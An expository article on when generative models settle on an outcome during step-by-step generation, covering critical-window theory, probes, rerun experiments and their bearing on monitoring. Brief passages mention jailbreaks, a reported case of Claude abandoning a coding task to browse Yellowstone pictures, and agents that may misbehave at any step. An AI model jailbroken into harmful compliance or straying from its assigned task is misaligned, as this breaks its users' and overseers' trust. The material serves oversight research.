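# When Generative Models Commit to an Outcome, and Where Along the Way to Oversee Them

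## How outputs are built step by step, and what it means to say a choice was made at one step

Generative models are machine-learning systems that produce text, images, audio or other data. Most of them build an output through many small steps. A chatbot writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time, and an image generator turns random noise into a picture over many passes. The series of steps that produces an output is called its trajectory. Many steps affect only details such as wording or texture, but others may determine the outcome, such as whether a chatbot refuses or complies, whether a solution is right or wrong, or whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. Knowing where along the trajectory the outcome is settled would be useful to developers who want to train, monitor or correct these systems.

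### Three kinds of generation

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. After "so long and thanks for", in the textbook's example, "all" gets 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33. A program then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. If the program drew "all", "the" has a probability of 0.77 at the next step. This repeats until the program draws a stop token or the text reaches a length limit.

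The rule for drawing a token can vary. Two rules covered in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture are greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold a set share of the probability. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Chance enters at the draw, and because greedy decoding involves no chance, the prompt fixes the whole reply under that rule.

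To train an image diffusion model, a fixed procedure repeatedly adds a little random noise to a picture until, according to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), no trace of the original remains, and a neural network learns to reverse this. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each denoising step it removes some of the noise that the network detects and then, in the version that *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) describes, adds back a small amount of fresh noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as coarse-to-fine, with broad structure appearing before detail. It also describes a deterministic version that adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise alone determines the picture, although a person looking at that noise could not tell whether the picture will show a cat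 or a dog.

Diffusion language models apply the idea to text, with mask symbols in place of noise. Generation starts from a row of masks, each standing for a missing token. At every step, the model predicts all the missing tokens in parallel, and the program keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again (*DSL-LLaDA*, 2026). It often keeps those with the highest confidence, so the end of a sentence can appear before its beginning. Ordinary left-to-right generation is the special case in which the program always fills the leftmost gap (*The Flexibility Trap*, 2026). In the standard design, a token stays fixed once it is filled in (*Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). Developers have built such models with up to 100 billion parameters (*From Interface to Inference*, 2026). For these models, "early" can mean early in the order of steps or early in the text,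 and a finding about one need not hold for the other.

Language models also run as agents that take actions, such as executing a command or editing a file. Each step is then an action, and randomness comes from the environment's response as well as from token sampling.

### Terms from training and measurement

Many current models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that precedes the answer. They do this in large part because of reinforcement learning fine-tuning, a late stage of training. In this stage, the model generates outputs, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For mathematics, grading can be as simple as checking the final answer. Often the whole trajectory receives a single grade, which doesn't show which of its thousands of tokens were responsible for the score.

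Training of this kind can pull a model far from its starting point, so developers commonly add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution, P, is from another, Q. It is the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's, averaged over all possible results with P's probabilities as weights. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. If P gives two results probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while Q gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2), or about 0.53 bits.

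A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute while processing a token) to predict some property, such as whether the final answer will be correct. Researchers often evaluate probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

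### Predicting an outcome, changing it, settling it

Saying when a model "chose" something requires first specifying the alternatives. An outcome class is the category of the finished output that matters for the question. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025), which presents a theory of the short "critical windows" in which such categories emerge, uses {cat, dog}, {right, wrong} and {unsafe, safe}. For a given class, the outcome probability p_t is the chance that the finished output will belong to that class if generation restarts from the state after step t and runs to the end. The initial value, p_0, is that chance when the model has only the prompt or, for an image generator with random sampling, only the starting noise and any text prompt.

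*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) measures the probability of each outcome by cutting a finished text at each token, letting the model complete it many times, and tallying the endings. In one illustration, a model asked about the British head of state tends to answer Queen Elizabeth if its reasoning contains "the current year is 2021" and King Charles if the year is 2024 instead.

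Three different claims can hide behind the remark that a model made its choice at step t:

- Decodability: an observer can predict the final outcome from the model's state at step t.
- Leverage: replacing step t by another likely step would move the outcome probability.
- Commitment: from step t on, rerunning the rest would rarely change the outcome.

In the head-of-state example they occur close together. The outcome is open before the year appears, the year has high leverage, and the outcome is mostly settled after it. They are also linked in theory. If an observer could predict the result of random sampling without error at step t, p_t would have to be 0 or 1, which is commitment. Real predictors make errors, and a predictor can reach a respectable AUROC mainly by telling easy prompts from hard ones.

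Multi-digit addition shows that information can be readable from a model's activations without giving a usable way to control its output. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model at successive stages of training. Probes could read the carries passed between columns from the model's activations, and did about as well before reinforcement learning as after it. But when Dalton replaced the activations just before a column's calculation with those from a problem with the opposite carry, the model did not produce the full answer that the swap should have caused in any of 64 test cases. This result applies only to the places Dalton tried.

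Dalton then interrupted the written reasoning at many points and demanded an answer. On problems that the model eventually got right, it could often answer correctly straight from the prompt, but its accuracy dropped as the reasoning began and recovered only near the end. Halfway through, no more than 18.8% of trajectories in any tested combination had reached the point from which every later interruption also gave the right answer. Some of the drop may come from the method, since a model stopped while working on a column tends to report that column instead of the full answer. Dalton notes this limitation, and the test is not the same as rerunning the trajectory many times. Still, a correct answer at the prompt clearly did not mean that the outcome was settled.

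A probe can also succeed for a reason that has little to do with the outcome. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested probes on logic puzzles with several candidate answers, using activations from the token just before the reasoning first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate about to be named 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% by chance. A probe of the same design, trained to find the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, barely above its chance level of 18.6%. An "answer probe" that scores well just before the model writes its answer may therefore be detecting the next word. The result reversed in a different model that answered multiple-choice questions and was tested with a different type of probe. There, the final answer was far easier to read than the next candidate. Han and colleagues could not determine which of these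 differences caused the reversal.

A choice that can be predicted early from a model's activations can still be changed. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed the activations along the direction the probe had found, the behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. Because the push was an outside intervention, this doesn't show that the outcome was still open under ordinary sampling, and the choice may have been nearly certain without it.

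Some steps also affect the outcome more than others. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) took models that reason in six internal vectors instead of written text and erased one vector at a time. How often the answer changed depended on which vector they erased, and in several settings it changed most often when they erased one in the middle. They also found that the output could favor one answer before the internal state had settled.

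### How much one step decides

For a yes-or-no outcome, we can divide the credit exactly among the steps because p_t is a martingale, which means its expected value after the next step equals its current value. If p_t is 0.5, the next step may raise or lower it, but the average of the possible new values, weighted by the probability of each next step, is still 0.5. This is because p_t already counts every continuation in proportion to its probability.

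The rest is algebra. Write d for the change from p_t to p_{t+1}. Then:

1. Squaring the new value gives p_{t+1}² = p_t² + 2·p_t·d + d².
2. On average the middle term vanishes, since d averages zero whatever p_t is. So each step raises the average of p² by exactly the average of d².
3. Adding up all the steps, the total of the average squared changes equals the average of p² at the end minus p_0² at the start.
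4. At the end the outcome is known, so p is 0 or 1 and equals its own square. Its average is p_0, again because there is no drift.

The total is therefore p_0 − p_0², and the identity reads:

p_0(1 − p_0) = sum over all steps of the expected value of (p_{t+1} − p_t)²

The left side is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, which measures how uncertain the outcome was at the start. The right side divides that variance among the steps. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) derived the result for a person revising beliefs as evidence comes in, and used it to test whether forecasters change their minds too much. The argument does not require the beliefs to be a person's.

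If a prompt has p_0 = 0.5, the uncertainty left to resolve is p_0(1 − p_0) = 0.25. A step that moves the probability to either 0.9 or 0.1 has a squared change of 0.4² = 0.16, so it resolves 64% of that uncertainty. Later steps resolve the remaining 0.09, and in one trajectory in ten they will reverse the outcome that this step made likely. If 100 steps contributed equally instead, each would resolve 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical move of five percentage points.

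If p_0 = 0.98, the variance left to resolve during generation is only 0.0196, because the prompt has already settled almost everything. A step could account for most of that remainder and still matter very little. Experiments that pool many prompts can hide this. If half the prompts have p_0 = 0.98 and half have p_0 = 0.02, the outcome looks like an even split overall, with variance 0.25, but 92% of that variance lies between prompts and only 8% arises during generation.

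The identity holds on average, but a single trajectory can look quite different. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who wins an election unless he makes a gaffe on one of the remaining days. With ten days left and an even chance overall, his probability of winning rises slightly each day he avoids a gaffe and falls to zero on the day he makes one, so every defeat happens in one step. Yet each day's average share runs only from about 7% for the first day to 13% for the last, because the gaffe can come on any day. An agent with a small chance of misbehaving at every action would follow the same pattern. A few steps can therefore decide each trajectory even when no fixed position is worth watching.

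The percentages also depend on the choice to square the changes. Augenblick and Rabin show that one can replace the variance with entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, and the squared changes with KL divergences. The step from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1 then accounts for 0.53 of 1 bit, or 53% rather than 64%. Absolute changes would not work, because small moves back and forth can add up to any total.

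In practice, sampling error is the bigger problem. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the identity to the beliefs of AI agents, notes that independent errors in the estimates add twice their variance to every squared change. With 20 reruns per step and p_t near 0.5, this adds 0.025 per step, or 2.5 over 100 steps, which is ten times the quantity under study. Without a correction, this noise makes influence look spread out when it may not be.

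A token's unpredictability doesn't measure how much it changes p_t. *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also describes text generation as a martingale, but its martingale adds up the gaps between the tokens drawn and the probabilities the model gave them. The model may be equally likely to choose "big" or "large", and that choice changes the sum without necessarily changing p_t.

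For any model and outcome, we can use p_t to measure whether decisions are concentrated, meaning that a few steps account for most of the squared change, and whether they are early, meaning that most of the squared change happens in the first part of the trajectory. If the outcome of a reply depends on whether its first word is "Sorry" or "Sure", the decision is concentrated and early. A decision can also be concentrated but late, as when a calculation goes wrong in its last line, and a monitor that read only the opening would miss the error.

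## Why commitment can be abrupt: the mathematical theory

The variance identity fixes the total uncertainty that the steps of a trajectory resolve, but not how much each step resolves. The theory of critical windows explains when a short stretch of the trajectory resolves most of the uncertainty. Physicists and computer scientists first developed the theory for image diffusion, and a 2025 theorem extended it to language models.

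### One valley becomes two

*Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) begins with a diffusion model trained on only two numbers, −1 and 1. Generation starts from a random number and has to end at one of the two. The number moves like a ball rolling over a landscape while random noise shakes it. Early on, the landscape has a single valley centred on 0, and a push to the left or right hardly matters because the ball rolls back. Later, the valley floor rises into a hump with a new valley on each side, and the ball has to fall into one of them. Once the ball is well inside a valley, pushes again have little effect.

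The hump appears when the surviving fraction of the original signal passes √(√2 − 1), or about 0.64. Noise near this moment grows instead of dying out, so it almost entirely determines whether the outcome is −1 or 1. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, because each ball ends up on one side even though the landscape stays symmetric throughout.

Raya and Ambrogioni also tested trained image models by skipping the first steps of generation. They fed in pure noise at a later step, where the model would normally receive a partly denoised image. As they moved the starting point later, image quality stayed about the same up to a certain step and then fell sharply, on every dataset they tried. This fits the idea that the earliest steps decide little, although the test measured image quality, not which class of image the model produced.

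In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) studied how the point at which a model commits to a class depends on d, the number of values that make up a picture. They measured this point in noise time, which is 0 for the clean picture and large for nearly pure noise, so generation runs from large values down to 0. They ran a trajectory down to some noise time, made two copies of its state, finished each copy with fresh noise, and checked whether both landed in the same class. The chance that they match rises from 1/2 near pure noise to 1 at noise time 0.

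This experiment measures the uncertainty in the variance identity. If the outcome probability at the copying point is p, the copies agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², or 1 − 2p(1 − p). Biroli and colleagues place the transition, which they call speciation, where the copies agree about 77.5% of the time. By that formula, 55% of the initial variance is gone by then.

For two equally likely clusters, speciation happens at a noise time of about ½ log d and lasts a constant time. It becomes instantaneous only if we measure time in units of ½ log d and let d go to infinity. For real datasets, Biroli and colleagues estimate the speciation time t from the equation Λe^(−2t) = 1, where Λ is the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most. Roughly, the class settles when the noise no longer hides the largest difference in the data.

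These calculations borrow methods from physics that are often accurate but not fully rigorous. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) proved bounds that hold for any number of groups if each group has a single well-behaved peak (a condition called strong log-concavity). But the error bound grew with the dimension of the data, and the proof relied on mathematics specific to continuous random motion, so it did not apply to text.

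### A theorem for images and text

In *Blink of an eye*, Li and colleagues removed both limits. They started from the fact that diffusion and left-to-right text generation both reverse a process that destroys information step by step. This process adds noise to a picture, or deletes the tokens of a text one at a time, starting from the end.

In their thought experiment, someone damages a finished output in this way and has the model regenerate what is missing. If the output is a story about a brown cat, the regenerated story is still about a brown cat after light damage. After more damage, "cat" may survive but "brown" may not, so the new story may be about a black cat. If almost nothing survives, the new story may be about a dog.

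The theorem compares groups of outputs by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For a small tolerance ε, Li and colleagues define two amounts of damage:

- T_end is the smallest amount at which damaged brown-cat stories are within ε of damaged cat stories in general. The colour has become unreadable.
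- T_start is the largest amount at which damaged cat stories are still at least 1 − ε² away from all other damaged stories. The animal is still readable.

For any amount of damage between T_end and T_start, the theorem guarantees that regenerating brown-cat stories produces nearly a random sample of cat stories. The total variation distance between the two distributions is at most ε(1 + max(1, W)/√2), where W is the probability of all other stories divided by the probability of cat stories. If half of all stories are about cats and ε is 0.01, the bound is 0.017.

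As an intermediate step, the proof compares brown-cat stories with random cat stories. After this much damage, the two are nearly indistinguishable. Regenerating both by the same procedure can't make them easier to tell apart, because no procedure restores information that the damage removed. The two sets of regenerated stories therefore differ by at most ε.

We still need to check that damaging and regenerating random cat stories gives back random cat stories. This would hold exactly if the model could write only about cats. The model can write about other animals, but it rarely will here, because damaged cat stories overlap so little with other damaged stories. These rare exceptions account for the second part of the bound, ε·max(1, W)/√2.

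The bound is weaker for rare outcomes because W is larger. If the group in question makes up 1% of outputs, W is 99, and the same ε of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.71, which guarantees very little. Restoring the bound to 0.017 requires an ε of about 0.00024, so damaged members of the group must be almost perfectly distinguishable from everything else.

Between T_end and T_start, regeneration keeps the animal and loses the colour. With enough further damage, it loses the animal too. The critical window for the animal is the range of damage over which regeneration changes from always producing cat stories to producing any kind of story. Generation passes through this range in the opposite direction, and the animal is settled there. The theorem does not establish that the range is narrow, which takes a calculation for each kind of data.

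### The width of the window for two clusters

Suppose the data come from two equally likely Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. By noise time t, the noising process has moved the centres to e^(−t)μ and −e^(−t)μ and added just enough noise to keep the standard deviation at 1. Only a point's position along the line through the centres helps to tell the clusters apart, so the problem reduces to two bell curves centred at m and −m, where m is e^(−t) times the length of μ.

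The total variation distance between these curves is 2Φ(m) − 1, where Φ(m) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below m. From the same two curves we can work out how much of the outcome's variance generation has resolved by the time it reaches a given m:

| Shrunken mean length m | Distance between clusters | Variance already resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 55% |
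| 3 | 0.997 | 99.6% |

Nearly all of the commitment happens while m grows from 0.1 to 3. Since m changes by a factor of e for each unit of noise time, this window always lasts ln 30, or about 3.4 units. If μ has 10,000 coordinates that all equal 1, its length is 100 and the window runs from noise time 6.9 down to 3.5. With a million coordinates, the length is 1,000 and the window runs from 9.2 down to 5.8. The higher dimension moves the window towards the noisy end, where generation begins, but does not widen it.

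However, developers choose how many denoising steps to use for each stretch of noise time, so the same window can take a few steps or many.

Classes can also separate sharply when they have the same average. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a criterion from Achilli and colleagues. Under it, noise merges two classes once the average evidence for the right class is no larger than that evidence's random variation between samples. The criterion applies even to classes that differ only in their internal patterns, such as chains of magnetic spins at different temperatures.

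### Where windows fall in text

Noise in text replaces or hides symbols instead of blurring them, but similar transitions occur. Takahashi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models*, used the speciation criterion of Biroli and colleagues to derive a formula for the speciation time when the data are binary symbols that noise flips at random. They confirmed the formula in simulations and in a model trained on black-and-white images of handwritten digits.

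For masked text, we can calculate the window by hand. Li and colleagues consider a diffusion language model that can produce only two texts, which differ at D positions. If noise masks each token independently with probability q, the choice between the texts stays hidden only when all D differing positions are masked, which has probability q^D. For D = 100, this probability falls from 0.99 to 0.01 as q goes from 0.9999 to 0.955. Generation starts with everything masked, so the model almost always makes the choice within the first 5% of the unmasking. The window is early and narrow because revealing any one of the hundred differing tokens settles the choice. If D = 1, the model makes the choice when it fills in the one differing position, which may happen at any point.

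A window can also be narrow and late. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models*, studied a model whose possible outputs are a random collection of e^(κd) strings, each d bits long. Picking out one string takes about (κ/ln 2)·d bits, so under masking the string becomes identifiable once about that many of its bits have appeared. That is 29% of the bits for κ = 0.2, the value in their simulations, and would be 87% for κ = 0.6.

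The window in this example narrows as the strings get longer, wherever it is located. Up to logarithmic factors, the fraction of the noise range it covers shrinks like 1/d under masking, and like 1/√d if the noise swaps in random symbols or is Gaussian. Chen and Wang show that a narrower window can slow generation, because a sampler has to find the window before it can produce anything useful. In the worst case, finding it takes on the order of d runs of the network for masked models and √d for the other two kinds.

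Li and colleagues treat the replies of a chatbot that writes from left to right as a mixture of harmful and safe ones. The two kinds look the same up to some position and become almost completely distinguishable over the next k tokens, which form the critical window. Their first example is jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They put the position at the first token in this case, because they assume that safe replies open with a refusal. Their other example is a demonstration in which Anthropic's model Claude broke off a coding task to look at pictures of Yellowstone. There, the window lies where the model starts searching for the pictures. In both cases, they assume the position rather than derive it from the theorem.

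They also model problem solving as a random walk. At each step, a solver moves forward with probability 0.5 + Δ in a strong mode or 0.5 − Δ in a weak mode, and otherwise moves back. The outcome class is the mode, which an observer can infer by counting forward steps. After n steps, the expected counts for the two modes differ by 2Δn, and each count has a standard deviation of about √n/2. Half the difference divided by the standard deviation is 2Δ√n, which plays the same role as m for the two clusters. It reaches 1 after 1/(4Δ²) steps and 3 after 9/(4Δ²) steps. For Δ = 0.05, those are 100 and 900 steps.

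The width of this window is therefore of order 1/Δ² and does not depend on the length of the solution. A 900-step window is abrupt in a 100,000-step solution, where it covers under 1% of the steps, but it would cover nearly all of a 1,000-step solution. Evidence builds up within the window through hundreds of small moves, none of them decisive, so a critical window need not contain a forking token, which is a single token whose replacement would substantially change the outcome probability.

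### Windows within windows

Generating an output usually involves many choices. A picture might become recognisable as an animal, then as a cat, then as a brown cat. Li and Chen proved that when Gaussian clusters are nested inside larger clusters, a diffusion model makes these choices at separate noise times, from coarse to fine. Li and colleagues extended this result to text and to more general groups, which they arrange as a tree. Each split in the tree has its own critical window.

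Diffusion is unlikely to produce long series of this kind. Noise shrinks all distances by the same factor, so two splits have separate windows only if they differ greatly in scale. If a window lasts from m = 0.1 to m = 3, the clusters at the coarser split must lie at least 30 times as far apart as those at the finer one. Five separate windows would need distances spanning a factor of 30⁴, or 810,000. When cluster centres lie at random positions in a high-dimensional space, the distances between them are all about equal, and every split falls into the same window.

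In text, each token can settle a new question and leave later ones open. A story may mention a pet in its first line, a vehicle in its second and a meal in its third, and each choice can be abrupt. The number of successive windows can therefore grow in proportion to the length of the text. Li and colleagues speculate that this might let left-to-right models learn more complex hierarchies of features than diffusion models can. The order of the windows depends on the generator as well as the content. Li and colleagues show that a suitable procedure can settle the same set of blanks in any order.

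Real data may not form a few clean levels. Garnier-Brun, Biroli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes*, analysed artificial data with clusters inside clusters at every scale. Speciation then becomes a cascade, in which the trajectory commits to finer and finer branches. The noise levels of the first and last commitments can differ by orders of magnitude. For a middle value of the parameter that sets how rough the data are, making the disorder ten times as strong multiplies the ratio between these noise levels by a thousand. The earliest splits are also the sharpest. For data like these, a broad class such as "animal" could still be decided in a short window, but a very specific one would emerge gradually over much of the cascade.

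### Competition between nearby branches

The results so far describe whole populations of outputs. *The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics* (Sakamoto and Sakamoto, 2026) examines a single diffusion trajectory. At any moment, the noisy sample could have come from several parts of the data, which the paper calls branches. The denoising direction is a weighted average of the directions towards these branches. In most places one branch is clearly the nearest and dominates the average. The interesting places are where two or more branches are about equally near.

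With two equally dense branches at squared distances S₁ and S₂, the weight of the first is

1 / (1 + exp((S₁ − S₂) / 2σ²))

where σ is the noise level. Take a point that is very slightly nearer to the first branch, with S₂ − S₁ = 0.02. At σ = 1 the first branch has a weight of 50.2%, so the small difference in distance is irrelevant. At σ = 0.1 the weight is 73%, and at σ = 0.05 it is 98%.

The width of the band where both branches have substantial weight is proportional to σ². When a trajectory crosses this band at low noise, its direction swings quickly from one branch to the other, even though its position changes smoothly. If one branch is denser, the band shifts slightly towards the less dense one.

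If each branch is a single data point, the formula is exact, and the weight is the probability that the noisy state came from that point. For an ideal sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, the weight is also the probability that the sampler ends at that point. A small random displacement can therefore change the outcome inside the band but has little effect elsewhere. Sakamoto and Sakamoto used this idea to build the Critical Boundary Detector, which measures how much the denoising direction changes when the state moves slightly.

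For anything more complicated than isolated points, the formula is a low-noise approximation that holds only if the branches are smooth and well separated near the point in question. Sakamoto and Sakamoto leave masked text and other discrete data to future work. They also found that the outcome becomes final shortly after the band is crossed.

### Outcomes that fit the theory badly

All of these results need classes that are distinguishable in the finished outputs. Two clusters whose means have length 1 are only 0.68 apart before any noise, so for a small ε no T_start exists. Politeness may be like this, since many replies are neither clearly polite nor clearly rude. T_end can also be larger than T_start, and Li and colleagues point out that their bound is then empty. The framework that *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) follows also requires the labels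 to correspond to real components of the data, not an arbitrary division. For example, we could clearly label replies by whether they have an even number of words, but we would learn nothing from that label about how a reply took shape.

Some clear and important classes have no narrow window either. One example is the earlier agent that has the same small chance of misbehaving at each of N actions. By step n, about n/N of the trajectories that end up harmful already contain misbehavior, and the rest still look exactly like safe ones. The total variation distance between harmful and safe trajectories therefore rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the critical window for the class is as long as the trajectory.

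The theorem does not imply that windows come early. The windows in the two-cluster and two-text examples are early because thousands of coordinates or a hundred tokens all reveal the same choice. We should therefore expect an early window for an outcome that shows in many parts of the output, such as the subject of a picture, while the window must be late for an outcome that depends only on the end of the output.

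The theory is also hard to apply to a trained model. T_start and T_end depend on distances between whole distributions of damaged outputs, and estimating those distances for a language model usually takes a very large number of samples. For image models, *Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that there was no practical way to locate the windows when the data distribution is unknown, and proposes a method based on information theory. A more direct approach is to run the thought experiment on a real model.

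## Rerunning generation from partway: experiments on images and text

Researchers can run the thought experiment behind critical windows on a trained model without knowing its data distribution. They stop generation at some step and have the model complete the partial output many times with fresh randomness. A classifier, an answer checker or a second language model then sorts the finished outputs into outcome classes. The share in a given class estimates p_t, the probability of that outcome at that step. Repeating this at many steps along one trajectory shows where p_t changes.

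To measure how much a particular step affects the outcome, the experimenter also replaces it with another step the model could have taken, reruns generation from both versions, and compares the results. This is more direct than predicting the outcome with a probe, because the experimenter counts what the model goes on to produce from a fixed starting point. A probe can score well by detecting the next word or by telling easy prompts from hard ones. Reruns also stay within what the model might have generated anyway, unlike experiments that push its activations in a chosen direction.

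Rerunning generation from every token takes a lot of computation. If a reply has 1,000 tokens and an experimenter reruns it 100 times from each one, the reruns average about 500 tokens and total 50 million. A reply twice as long takes four times as many. The estimates are still rough, with a standard error of 5 percentage points when p_t is near 0.5. With only 12 reruns per token, the standard error rises to 14 points.

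Experimenters test only some of the possible cut points, or search by halving. To halve, they rerun generation from the middle, then repeat the search only in the half where the outcome's probability changed. Halving finds a single decisive token among 1,000 in about ten rounds, but it can miss two tokens whose effects cancel.

### Restarting half-finished images

Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, ran the experiment on EDM, an image generator from Nvidia. The model was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. Khilar paused the generation of 320 images at 12 noise levels each, restarted it 12 times from every pause, and used a separate classifier to label the 46,080 results. Khilar counted an image as settled at a pause if at most one of the 12 restarts from that pause, and at most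 one from each later pause, landed in a different category from the original.

The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. It starts at 80 and falls to nearly 0. For the median image, the choice between vehicle and animal settled at a noise level of 2.4 and the exact class at 1.1, which is the coarse-to-fine order that the theory predicts.

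Khilar's sampler took 256 steps. According to the formula for its noise schedule, the noise level reaches 2.4 about 60% of the way through and 1.1 about 70%, so more than half of the steps pass before the median image is committed to even the broadest category. A different step spacing would change these percentages.

Khilar also tried a method that needs no restarts and far less computation. A classifier scores many noisy images on how strongly they resemble one class rather than another, and the experimenter looks for the noise level at which the scores split into two clusters. This put the 45 pairs of classes in a similar order to the restarts, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.88. But the noise levels it gave for the splits were unreliable. By the classifier's scores, vehicles split from animals at 5.8 times the noise level at which animals split from one another, while the restarts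 gave a ratio of about 2. Rescaling the scores was enough to shift the noise level of a split by a typical factor of 4.5.

In principle, prediction and regeneration should agree for images. If a model had learned its data perfectly, the probability that a restart ends as a horse would equal the probability that a noisy real picture in the same state came from a horse. A classifier trained on noisy pictures estimates the second probability, and its estimates agreed well on average with the results of Khilar's restarts. EDM's main error was to draw some classes too often and others too rarely. DDPM, an older model, had the same fault, and its classes also separated about 20% later in noise level than those of the real pictures, a delay that can't be found by studying the data alone.

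### Starting from nearly identical noise

Restarts can reach different outcomes only if the sampler adds fresh randomness. A deterministic sampler adds none, so p_t is 0 or 1 from the beginning. In *Early Semantic Commitment in Diffusion Sampling*, Reichherzer instead compared pairs of nearly identical starting noises. Some pairs ended in pictures of the same kind and others in pictures of different kinds, and Reichherzer looked for the point at which the two groups began to differ.

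The study measures progress by signal fraction, roughly the share of a partly generated image's variance that comes from the picture rather than from noise. The partly generated images differed detectably between the groups only once the signal fraction reached about 1%. But a diffusion model also predicts the finished picture at every step, and those predictions already differed between the groups at 0.017%, a signal fraction about 60 times smaller.

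The two points differ sixtyfold in signal fraction but much less in steps. On the original DDPM noise schedule, for example, they come about 7% and 33% of the way through generation. On Khilar's scale, their noise levels are about 77 and 10, far above the levels at which the restarted images settled. The comparison is rough because the noise level at which classes settle also depends on image size.

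The early signal was also a difference between group averages. Predicting whether a particular pair would end apart became possible only at larger signal fractions, so an overseer who wanted to stop individual images would have to wait until then.

### Guiding or prompting only some of the steps

If the outcome settles in a short stretch of the generation, intervening only there might work as well as intervening throughout. Guiding only part of the generation goes back at least to 2024, when Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, whom Khilar cites, reported that guidance in a limited interval of noise levels improved image quality.

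Sakamoto and Sakamoto used their Critical Boundary Detector to choose the interval. In their simplest case, the data lie on a horizontal line and a vertical line that cross, and a constant push makes more samples end on the vertical one. Applying the push only near the band where the lines compete recovered 86% of that effect.

They then tested a DDPM trained on CIFAR-10. The push was classifier guidance, which adjusts each denoising step towards images that a classifier assigns to a chosen class, in this case airplanes. Each condition covered 25 images.

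| Where guidance applied | Guided steps | Share classed as airplanes |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 4% |
| Every step | 250 | 100% |
| Band chosen with the detector | 10 | 96% |
| Comparison band elsewhere | 11 | 4% |

Guidance in the two bands changed the pictures by about the same amount on a standard measure of visual difference, but only guidance in the detected band, which covered 4% of the steps, changed the class.

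The detected band runs from step 70 to step 30 in the model's usual countdown from 1,000 to 0, so it starts when about 93% of generation is over. On Khilar's noise scale, that is about 0.24 to 0.11. The comparison band is at about 0.81 to 0.64, much closer to the 1.1 at which the class of the median EDM image was settled. Guidance therefore worked when restarts would rarely change the class, and failed closer to the point where the class is normally settled.

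Strong guidance can apparently overturn an outcome that the model's own sampling would not change. It may also add fine detail that makes a classifier label the image an airplane when a person would not. Either way, the experiment measures what guidance can do at each step, which matters for steering but does not show when the model commits to an outcome.

Sakamoto and Sakamoto ran Stable Diffusion 3.5, a text-to-image model, for eight steps and switched prompts at the point where the detector's signal rose fastest. The first prompt determined the subject of the picture, and the second only added details. When the prompt changed from a golden retriever in a meadow to a volcanic eruption, the picture still showed the dog, but with lava-like elements. When the order was reversed, the picture still showed the volcano, but with dog-like features.

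Other features of a picture can settle at other times. Sakamoto and Sakamoto also tested the same model by adding noise during one short window at a time while it drew a dog in front of Mount Fuji. Noise in windows up to step 11 gave cartoon-like results. Between steps 12 and 15 the results switched to a cinematic style. Noise in the late windows had little effect, and the picture kept its composition whichever window was used.

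The detector was less reliable on Stable Diffusion than on the small images of CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, its signal had an average correlation of 0.93 with the visual effect of added noise over five trajectories. Over 30 runs of Stable Diffusion with six prompts, the rank correlation had an average strength of 0.58, and for one prompt it had the wrong sign.

For some outcomes, intervening in any one short stretch of generation may also not be enough. Khilar used guidance to correct the proportions of the classes that a model draws. In an artificial problem with six classes, correcting only the noisier part of generation achieved some of the effect, as did correcting only the cleaner part, and the two effects added up to roughly that of correcting throughout. On CIFAR-10, Khilar could not determine where in generation the correction was needed.

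### Tokens that change the answer

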